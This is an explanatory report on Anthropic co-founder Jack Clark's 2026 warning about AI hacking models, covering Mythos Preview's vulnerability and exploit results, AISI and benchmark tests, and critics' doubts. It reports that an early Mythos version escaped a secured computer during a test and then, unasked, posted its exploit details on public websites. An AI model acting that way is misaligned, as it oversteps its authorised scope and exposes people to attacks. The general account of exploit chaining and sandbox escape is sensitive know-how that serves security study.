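# Jack Clark's April 2026 warning about AI hacking

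## What did Jack Clark say, and what exactly did he predict?

On 13 April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, warned a business conference in Washington that the world would have to get ready for AI systems that can find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic had announced such a system, Mythos Preview, six days earlier. Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that Anthropic limited the model to selected customers because, it said, Mythos could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computers. Clark told the conference that he expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese developers to follow with models that anyone could download.

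Clark came to AI from journalism. He has a literature degree (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The billionaire Anthropic cofounder who majored in literature*, 2026) and covered technology for The Register and Bloomberg, according to the American magazine Reason, which interviewed him in June 2026. That month he also described his career change on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast (edited text in The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). While at Bloomberg he printed out research papers and graphed how fast AI systems were improving at tasks such as recognising images and playing Atari games, and he thought he saw the start of an exponential curve. In August 2016 he told a colleague that he was leaving because AI was "more important than anything else". He worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, before Anthropic.

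Clark is head of public benefit at Anthropic and leads the Anthropic Institute, a research group whose economists, lawyers, weapons specialists and others study how AI affects the world. Part of his job is therefore to tell governments and the public what the company's models can do. By his own account, he has tended to underestimate AI progress, which also bears on what he said in Washington. On Odd Lots he called himself a "technological pessimist", meaning that he had expected steady improvement but less of it than some colleagues did. He had not expected AI to have taken over most programming by 2026.

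The conference, Semafor World Economy, coincided with the spring meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Clark's session was titled "Building Intelligent Enterprises", and 501 chief executives were present, according to a blog account carried by Legaltech Monitor. Besides discussing hacking, he argued for keeping American controls on exports of computing power to China, said that entry-level unemployment might reach 20% in some sectors, and raised the possibility of new taxes on AI companies. He also confirmed that Anthropic was discussing Mythos with the Trump administration despite a contract dispute with the Pentagon, as Alper reported in *Anthropic talking to the Trump administration about its next AI model* (2026).

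### The terms of the warning

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that someone could use to make a program do what its owner does not allow, much like a faulty latch on a building's side door. An *exploit* is a working method for using that flaw, like a way to get the door open without a key. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are separate skills, and Mythos worried Anthropic because it had both.

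A *zero-day* is a security flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Once they find out, they can release a *patch*, a software update that removes the flaw. A patch protects a system only after someone installs it, and the time between release and installation can be more dangerous than the time before release, because attackers can also learn about the flaw from the announcement.

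People can use closed AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through a website, an app or a programming interface, so their developers can screen requests for help with hacking and refuse suspicious ones. The developer of an *open-weight model* releases its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model without the developer screening their requests.

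Misuse is much harder to prevent with open models. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking and can shut down an account, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). A downloaded copy has no such filter, and its developer cannot recall it. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. But businesses and scientists can run open models on their own computers and adapt them, usually for less money, and Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argues that open models keep power over the technology from concentrating in a few hands. The Chinese part of Clark's forecast therefore matters more than its length suggests, because a rival company with a closed model can monitor its customers and refuse some of them, but nobody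 can do that once the weights are public.

### Clark's words and the reporters' words

Three news organisations quoted the forecast directly, in slightly different wording. Washington Technology's *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) gave the fullest version. Clark said Mythos was "not a special model". He predicted "other systems just like this in a few months from other companies" and, "a year to a year and a half later", "open-weight models from China that have these capabilities". He concluded that "the world is going to have to get ready" for more powerful systems.

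Boak and O'Brien, writing for the Associated Press, gave the same statement, except that the Chinese models arrive "in a year to a year-and-a-half later". That wording is not quite grammatical and makes it harder to tell what date Clark was counting from.

The differences are greater in Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), the report by the conference's own host. Its opening sentence is about AIs "that can exploit vulnerabilities in websites within the next few months", but that wording is the reporter's, and only "get ready" is in quotation marks. No quotation from Clark in the three reports mentions websites, so counting hacked websites would test the reporter's summary rather than Clark's own warning. The word also does not fit what he was describing. Semafor's next paragraph is about unknown flaws that Mythos had found in every major web browser and operating system, and Washington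 Technology has him speaking of applications and operating systems. A browser runs on the user's own computer or phone, while a website runs on a server that somebody else looks after.

Semafor also put the Chinese models "within a year and a half", again in the reporter's words, which drops the lower end of Clark's range. This can change whether the forecast counts as correct. A Chinese model that appeared after six months would fall within Semafor's limit, but it would be at least half a year too early by Clark's own wording.

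Semafor quotes Clark as saying "open-source models", while the other two reports have "open-weight". Strictly, an open-source model comes with its training code and often its data as well as its weights, but many people in the industry use the terms interchangeably. For hacking, the weights are what matter, because someone can run a model without knowing how its developer trained it.

### Why he expected other companies to follow

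Clark told the audience why Anthropic had expected a model like Mythos. According to Washington Technology, the company's staff had noticed that existing models could be trained for cybersecurity work and that development was heading in that direction. They concluded that their next very large model would have such abilities "sort of inherent to it, rather than ones that we need to elicit". Eliciting an ability takes extra work, such as specialised training, carefully written instructions or added tools, while an inherent ability emerges as a by-product of making the model bigger and better in general.

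The forecast about rivals depends on this point, because if hacking skill comes with scale, any company that can pay for a comparable training run will get it, possibly without trying. Had Anthropic discovered a secret technique instead, other companies would have had to discover it too, and no one could have said how long that would take. Clark explained the general principle on Odd Lots in June, citing what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls "the bitter lesson", that feeding more computing power to fairly generic neural networks tends to beat clever specialised designs, and that new abilities emerge along the way.

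Clark's general claim has some support from outside Anthropic. Boak and O'Brien reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI and crypto czar and a prominent critic of the company, made a similar case on his podcast that week. He argued that models that get better at writing code get better at finding bugs, then at recognising which bugs are vulnerabilities, and then at combining several vulnerabilities into an exploit. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tested Mythos Preview, also thought it likely that developers would build more models with these capabilities.

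Their agreement does not extend to the timetable. Scale explains why others should follow, but the date depends on how far along their training runs were in April 2026, which Clark could only partly know. The Chinese interval also depends on other factors, including how much computing power Chinese developers can obtain and whether they choose to publish their best models. In the same session, Clark said that anyone who claimed America could sell computing power to China without losing ground was "horribly wrong", according to Legaltech Monitor. His range of a year to a year and a half may assume that export controls stay in force, though in the published quotations he did not state that condition or explain how he arrived at the figures.

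### The forecast in dates

Clark gave intervals without dates or probabilities. "A few months" usually means three to six, which from 13 April gives July to October 2026. The open-weight interval, a year to a year and a half, is harder to date because he may have counted it from the day he spoke or from whenever the other companies catch up.

| What Clark predicted | Starting point | Window |
|---|---|---|
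| Similar systems from other companies | The speech | July to October 2026 |
| Chinese open-weight models | The speech | April to October 2027 |
| Chinese open-weight models | Rivals catch up in July 2026 | July 2027 to January 2028 |
| Chinese open-weight models | Rivals catch up in October 2026 | October 2027 to April 2028 |

The wording in Washington Technology, with its "then" and "later", favours the longer wait. The Associated Press's "in a year" and the summary by Semafor's reporter favour counting from the speech. The published wording does not settle which reading is right, but both place the Chinese release between April 2027 and April 2028. By 30 September 2026, Anthropic was already saying that a Chinese open-weight model had hacking abilities in Mythos's class, as Ahmed reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026).

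Both parts of the prediction should be judged against Mythos Preview as it stood in April 2026. Clark spoke of "these capabilities", meaning the ones his audience had just heard about, so a stronger model that Anthropic built later does not change the standard. A model should match Mythos both at finding vulnerabilities and at producing working exploits. Tests by an outside body such as AISI deserve more weight than a developer's description of its own product.

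On that basis, Clark's prediction about rivals was right if other companies had such models by the end of October 2026. A single rival would make him only partly right, because he used the plural. The models did not have to be public, since Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public either. He was wrong if the best competing systems still clearly trailed the April version of Mythos at that point. If they had caught up as early as May, his timing would have been off, but his warning would have been more urgent.

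The Chinese part of the prediction requires a Chinese model with published weights. A Chinese model available only through its developer's website would not count, however capable, and neither would an American open-weight model, although it would give defenders the same trouble. Here too, if such a model arrived early, Clark would have been right about the direction but wrong about the speed. If none appeared before the window closed, that would count clearly against him.

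"Get ready" is advice, so it cannot turn out to be true or false by a given date. Clark's prediction was that certain tools would exist and that certain people would have them. In the published quotations, he did not predict any attacks. A year with few or no attacks would therefore not refute his prediction, and a serious break-in that relied on older tools would not confirm it. Evidence about attacks and repairs still helps to show how much the world needed to prepare.

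### What he said later in 2026

Clark repeated the core of the claim on Odd Lots on 17 June, but without April's timetable of "a few months". The hosts had asked when one of them would be able to use Fable, another powerful Anthropic model. The week before, according to the episode's page, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to block foreign access to its two leading models. Clark answered that "these models aren't special" and belonged to a general trend. Models from other companies would "surely come along", he said, and the capabilities would spread "at some point". He applied the claim to Anthropic's strongest models as a group, whereas in April he had made it only about Mythos.

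In the same conversation, Clark said China might be six to 12 months behind in AI and leaned towards 12, according to The Transcript Desk's text. Applied to a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, that lag would put a Chinese equivalent between October 2026 and April 2027. This is earlier than he had forecast in Washington, and it overlaps with the April window only at the start of that window. The comparison is loose because he was talking about the overall race between the two countries, not hacking in particular, and a Chinese company that catches up may still not release its model's weights.

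The remedy changed more. In April, Anthropic planned to let a select group of important companies use Mythos to find vulnerabilities in their own software before others had similar tools. By June, discussion had turned to who should have access at all. Nick Gillespie's interview for Reason, published on 24 June, discussed whether Anthropic should have held Mythos back from general release. In The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), a podcast dated 18 June, Clark compared the AI industry to a car with a gas pedal and no "brake pedal", and said he wanted to build the brake so that the world could choose to pause. His reason was to give society time to absorb the changes AI brings, a much wider concern than software flaws.

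On Odd Lots, Clark made a proposal closer to the original warning. He wanted a system to stop capabilities related to cyber and biological weapons from spreading widely, and suggested borrowing the "know your customer" checks that banks use to verify their clients' identities. A drug developer, for example, could then use the most powerful biological models while others could not. He acknowledged that this would be new. Governments can treat a jet engine in an airliner differently from one in a missile, but an AI model's dangerous abilities come together with its commercially valuable ones. The checks also work only while a company controls who uses its model, so they could slow the spread of closed systems like Mythos but not of the downloadable Chinese models that Clark had told his Washington audience to expect.

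## What had Anthropic's Mythos model shown it could do?

When Clark spoke, most of what the public knew about Mythos Preview came from Anthropic's announcement six days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks. Many were critical, and every major operating system and web browser had some.

Anthropic described only a handful of the flaws, because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Over 99% of all the flaws Mythos had found still had no patch that day, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic.

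### Three repaired flaws

Anthropic's announcement gave three examples of flaws that the software's developers had already patched. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for strong security and runs firewalls and other important equipment. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine remotely. Repeated crashes could bring down a company's network, though a crash alone would not let the attacker read or change anything on the machine.

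A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, could also cause a crash. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical, and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The flaw is better evidence of how long a bug can go unnoticed than of how much damage Mythos could do.

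The most serious of the three examples was in the kernel, or core, of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. Mythos found several vulnerabilities there and combined them so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* described this as a way to take over any machine running Linux, but left out that the attacker must already have ordinary access, for example through a stolen password.

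Mythos found nearly all the flaws without human help after the first instruction. The researchers put a program on a computer with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions and wrote a report. A second copy of Mythos then checked whether the flaw was real and worth attention. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

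Some users needed little expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, and by morning they had a working exploit.

Outsiders had to take the figure of "thousands" largely on trust. Security contractors had checked 198 of the reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and a rating within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if this pattern held for the remaining reports, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But the team sent the flaws that looked most severe to human checkers first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

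Anthropic also published digital fingerprints of some of its unreleased reports and exploits. The fingerprints don't reveal what the documents contain, but once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against its fingerprint and confirm that the company had it in April. Sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, and in June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence on whether it had.

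### From finding flaws to exploiting them

Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios, but it could rarely exploit the flaws it found.

Carlini and colleagues measured the difference using flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, and that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test setup lacked some of Firefox's defences, including its *sandbox*, a sealed-off area that limits what a program can reach, so an exploit that worked in the test might not have worked against the full browser.

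Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a formal version of the test with 250 attempts, in which almost every success relied on the same two flaws. The figure of 181 is therefore not a count of different flaws. Mythos still beat the earlier models after the researchers removed those two flaws. Overall, it could use four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

Mythos also had some success against more complete defences. In one case it combined four web browser vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

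Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and say the same improvements made it better at repairing flaws. Clark made the same point in Washington. Outsiders cannot check this explanation directly because the training data is private, but it fits the model's results on ordinary programming tests, where Anthropic reported the highest scores of any model so far.

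### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February. The company then decided against general release, largely because of the model's hacking skills, according to the model's system card. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, did not require this decision. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name exploit-building as a primary reason for it. They were most worried that Mythos could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then assemble those into a complete attack.

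Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Anthropic had first let a small group try the model, and Graham said their feedback was "overwhelmingly clear".

Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues compare the model with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input to see whether it breaks. People once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. The researchers expect AI to become one too in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

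Anthropic gave differing public estimates of how long the head start would last. Graham told Axios on the day of the announcement that rivals would release similar models in six to 18 months, but less than a week later Clark said "a few months". The Axios article gave the shorter estimate some support, because it reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan for using the time. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access to Mythos. They could use it to search their own code and open-source programs for flaws, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work.

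Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned. The company monitored how partners used the model but did not automatically block suspicious requests, because defenders testing a system often have to make the same requests as attackers.

The arrangement also brought Anthropic a lot of attention. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that the caution might be justified but that it had "elements of a publicity stunt".

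Anthropic has since widened access. In June, it offered Glasswing partners a successor, Mythos 5, which scored only modestly higher on hacking tests, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). In October, it expanded a separate scheme through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, and said Glasswing members would move into it.

### How researchers test hacking ability

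Finding a zero-day in real software is persuasive evidence that a model can hack, but it is a poor way to measure how well, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. Researchers mostly compare models using three kinds of test.

In a *capture-the-flag* task, the model has to break into a small test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little security knowledge to ten or more years in the field. Each task covers a narrow skill, and the best models now solve many of them easily. On Cybench, a public set of these challenges, Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic tried, succeeding in all ten attempts at each, and the company no longer considers the test informative.

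A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a complete attack. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines, as described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a model that is good at most of them can still get stuck on one. AISI therefore reports both how often a model finishes and how many steps it completes on average.

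*Exploit-building benchmarks* start from a flaw that is already public. In ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026), the model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and Edge, along with a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. The test measures how far the model can get towards a working exploit, not whether it can find the flaw.

Lee and Brumley divide that work into 16 capabilities on five levels. At the lowest level, the model only gets the faulty code to run. At the next, it triggers the flaw, usually causing a crash. It then gains some control inside V8's sandbox, extends that control beyond the sandbox, and finally makes the program run any code it likes. Many earlier tests counted a crash as success. A crash shows that a flaw is real, but an attacker gains little from only being able to crash a browser tab.

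Mythos Preview reached the top on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main test, and none of the eight publicly available models did so on any. Cheng and colleagues count a total of 21 when they include a second version of the test, in which automatic messages urged the model to keep going or to finish in time. Anthropic ran its own models, and the benchmark's creators then verified the results.

A widely quoted figure for Mythos appears to measure mainly crashes, not exploits. Axios reported that the model reproduced vulnerabilities and created ways to exploit them on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. That matches its score on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws on which Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Lee and Brumley point out that CyberGym mainly checks whether a model can trigger a flaw and cause a crash. On ExploitBench, where the model must take control, the comparable figure is 44%.

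A larger benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other software. With a two-hour limit and some defences switched off, Mythos built a working exploit from the intended flaw in 157 of the 898 cases, compared with 15 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

### AISI's results

The most important outside evidence is AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

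Mythos was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. If the three successful attempts completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos usually failed to finish, but an attacker who can try again may need only one success.

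This first version failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos got stuck in the part of the network made up of office computers, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved after further training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, so luck may explain part of the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result is clearer because no model had finished that range before. AISI also concluded that a model's abilities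 can change noticeably without the developer announcing a new model.

By then AISI was running out of hard tasks. It measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In February it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond that trend. Mythos succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in the set, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI therefore could not tell how far the model's ability exceeded what its tasks could measure, and it did not know whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

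### Well-defended networks

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. The model starts with access to the network, whereas a real attacker must first get in, perhaps by tricking an employee or exploiting a machine that faces the internet. The ranges also have no software to spot unusual activity and no security staff to disconnect an infected computer, though real companies often have both.

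The test also does not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model can try one approach after another without hiding its activity, while a human intruder who did the same might lose access within minutes. A high score therefore does not show that a model can avoid detection.

The tests may understate what Mythos could do. AISI limited how much text the model could read and write in each attempt, and Mythos was still making progress when it reached that limit. A determined attacker could pay to let the model continue past it.

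AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. It therefore advised organisations to take basic security measures: install security updates, control who has access to what, configure systems securely and keep good logs.

The other evidence about stronger defences is mixed. Anthropic's system card reports that in one outside test, an early version of Mythos found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. In a separate internal test, another early version broke out of a secured computer after being told to try. It gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites.

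ExploitBench tests models against some defenses, because it keeps V8's normal protections switched on. But these are built into one piece of software and don't react to an intruder as a security team would. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argued that future tests should include active defenders, because passive ranges may soon be too easy for models. AISI had already said in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and live responses to attacks, but the ranges it used that summer to compare open-weight and closed models still had no active defenders.

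## Was the warning exaggerated?

On the day Clark spoke in Washington, the American security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch of Mythos "very much a PR play by Anthropic" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), and complained that reporters were repeating the company's claims uncritically. A security company had already given some support for a similar view by reporting that cheap models could spot flaws Anthropic had showcased. In May, the lead developer of a widely used program said that Mythos had found only one vulnerability in it.

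### Publicity and commercial interest

Schneier acknowledged in the same post that the threat was real. He said that Mythos and similar models wrote working exploits without human help, and that people who were panicking were right about the problem, even if nobody could say exactly when it would arrive.

Schneier objected more to how little Anthropic had published. In an essay later that week, he and David Lie called the company's examples a "highlight reel" and pointed out that it had not said how often Mythos flagged sound code by mistake. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, experts still have to sort through them, so its successes alone don't show how useful it is.

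By June Schneier was more dismissive. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A commenter replied that Schneier could not know this while Anthropic was withholding its data. The objection is reasonable, because missing data is a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim but does not disprove it.

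Schneier also suggested a motive in a May essay for The Guardian. He argued that Mythos was very expensive to run and that Anthropic did not seem to have the resources for a general release. If so, the company lost little by holding the model back, and hints of dangerous abilities might raise its valuation.

Anthropic's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to give more weight to outside tests such as AISI's, though it doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated. The critics have commercial interests too. AISLE, the company that tested the cheap models, sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, says the system can search well-protected code for a fraction of what the leading models' approach costs, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

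One accusation of hype was partly corrected within weeks. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) questioned Anthropic's account of a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system related to OpenBSD. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic wrote to the blog to confirm that Mythos had found the flaw, and the blogger revised the post but kept most of the criticism. Mythos did the searching itself, but an expert had set up the search. Carlini explained that he had written the software that directed it and had then used separate software to build the exploit.

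David Sacks gave Anthropic credit for the warning and called the hacking threat "more on the real side", as Boak and O'Brien reported. He had first asked on his podcast whether the warning was part of the company's "Chicken Little routine", after the folk-tale chicken who thinks the sky is falling. He had also criticised Anthropic after Clark published an earlier essay on "appropriate fear" of AI, according to Ingram in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*. That history gives his concession some weight, though he based it on a general argument about coding ability, not on tests of Mythos.

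### Recognising a flaw and finding one

AISLE's experiment became the sceptics' main evidence. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, the piece of code that contained the FreeBSD flaw. The flaw let an attacker without a password take full control of a machine running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. All eight models spotted it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

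The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models explained it fully, and another came close. A third had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly but labeled the OpenBSD code robust. Fort concluded that hacking ability is "jagged", meaning that a model can excel at one security task and fail badly at another. He also concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model.

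But Fort had already done much of the searching for the models. He gave each one a single function, a short named block of code, and sometimes hinted at what to look for. An operating system contains a vast number of functions, almost all of them harmless. Fort acknowledged this and described his results as an upper limit on what the models would achieve searching without help.

A reader then found that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after its developers had fixed it. Fort reran each model three times on both versions of the code. Only one model recognised the repaired version as safe every time, and three called it vulnerable every time. A model that answered "vulnerable" to everything would have scored perfectly on the original test, but in a real search it would produce thousands of false alarms, making the one real flaw hard to find.

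In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, measured how much the narrowing had helped. It tested five models on the same two flaws, with eight attempts each, giving them first the whole file that contained the flaw and then only the relevant function. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts with the whole file, but identified at least two of the flaw's three components every time with only the function. With the whole FreeBSD file, only GPT-5.4 named the right function as the main problem, and it did so in two of eight attempts. With the function alone, it was right every time.

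Semgrep's results show that AISLE had set an easier task than the one Mythos completed, but not that older models could never have found these flaws. Anthropic ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD, and eight attempts are too few to detect a low success rate. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would fail all eight about 92% of the time, but would succeed about ten times in a thousand attempts. Semgrep also had no access to Mythos, so it could not measure how often Mythos would succeed under the same conditions.

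Good software around a model can do some of the narrowing that Fort did by hand. Vidoc Security used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 to review code in chunks and reported reproducing several of Anthropic's showcased findings. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that Mythos had already reported. The search took two and a quarter hours and cost $1.39. However, the researchers knew beforehand that the library contained a serious flaw, and someone choosing what to scan normally wouldn't know that.

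AISLE has better evidence from flaws that nobody knew about, so no one could have given its system hints. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it and helping to repair it. These findings support Fort's claim that a well-designed system can compete with Mythos at finding flaws. They don't support the popular version of that claim, that any small model can, because AISLE's system combines open models that it has trained further with other companies' closed ones.

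### The single flaw in curl

The other much-quoted result came from curl, a free tool that transfers data over networks. It runs on billions of devices, including phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader, accepted an offer of access to Mythos through Glasswing but never received it. Someone else ran the scan and sent him the results. Stenberg (2026) recalled in *curl up 2026 summary* that the first scan found only one low-severity problem.

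The results arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg's team accepted one, rejected three as false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and judged the fifth to be an ordinary bug with no effect on security. Epoch AI later counted one vulnerability and four false positives, which slightly understates Mythos's accuracy because one of those four was a real bug. The scan also reported about twenty ordinary bugs, very few of which were false alarms.

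Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. But he wrote that curl was only one program and that Mythos might do much better elsewhere. He thought all modern AI models were good at finding flaws, and he expected any project that had never used them to find a huge number once it did.

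Curl's June release weakened the usual defence, which is that curl was an unfair test. Its developers had searched it for decades with every available tool, so few flaws should have been left for Mythos to find. But the release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of which AISLE had reported, according to *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026). One was 25 years old, so it was already in the code when Mythos scanned it.

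Much the same happened in August. Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more, and within days AISLE found six more vulnerabilities, as Fort recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. In October, Stenberg brought curl's next release forward by a few weeks because one of the 22 flaws it would fix was unusually serious (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026).

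These results count against any claim that Mythos finds everything, but they do not prove that AISLE's system is better. A tool that searches second can only add flaws the first one missed. AISLE had also been scanning curl before May and had missed the flaw Mythos found. Ranking the two would require running both on the same version of the code with the same budget.

Curl is also a poor guide to ordinary software, most of which has never had this much attention. Even among well-tested programs, results have varied widely. Mozilla says it fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox after a search with Opus 4.6, and then another 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos. Schneier, who quoted Mozilla's account in his May newsletter, called 271 "an extraordinary number". A browser is much larger and more complicated than curl, so there are more places where flaws could occur.

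### A clear jump in building exploits

None of these objections has much bearing on exploits. Fort asked his models to describe how they would attack FreeBSD, and some gave plausible outlines, but he didn't ask them to build or run anything. He accepted that building exploits might depend more on having a leading model, but argued that defenders need to build them less often.

In its June review, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to measure the jump in AI hacking ability. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into one index and compared each model's score with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). If the earlier trend had continued, a model as capable as Mythos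 would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April.

The intervals are wide and overlap, so the size of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than the fact that both were ahead of schedule. Some of the scores came from the developers' own publications. Much of the rise came from four tests on which Mythos did especially well: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and a set of financial programs that Anthropic assembled.

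The index also helps explain why some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Schneier cited AISI's finding that the two models were comparable, and Epoch AI agrees that GPT-5.5 was very close to an early version of Mythos Preview, but the version that Glasswing partners received in April was stronger. Several of the benchmarks had also become too easy, and a test can't show how far apart two models are when both score close to the maximum.

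Harder tests do separate the models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Opus 4.8 38.1. The gap in completed exploits is larger, because the other models could do many of the early steps but rarely the last ones.

### More flaws, but also more money

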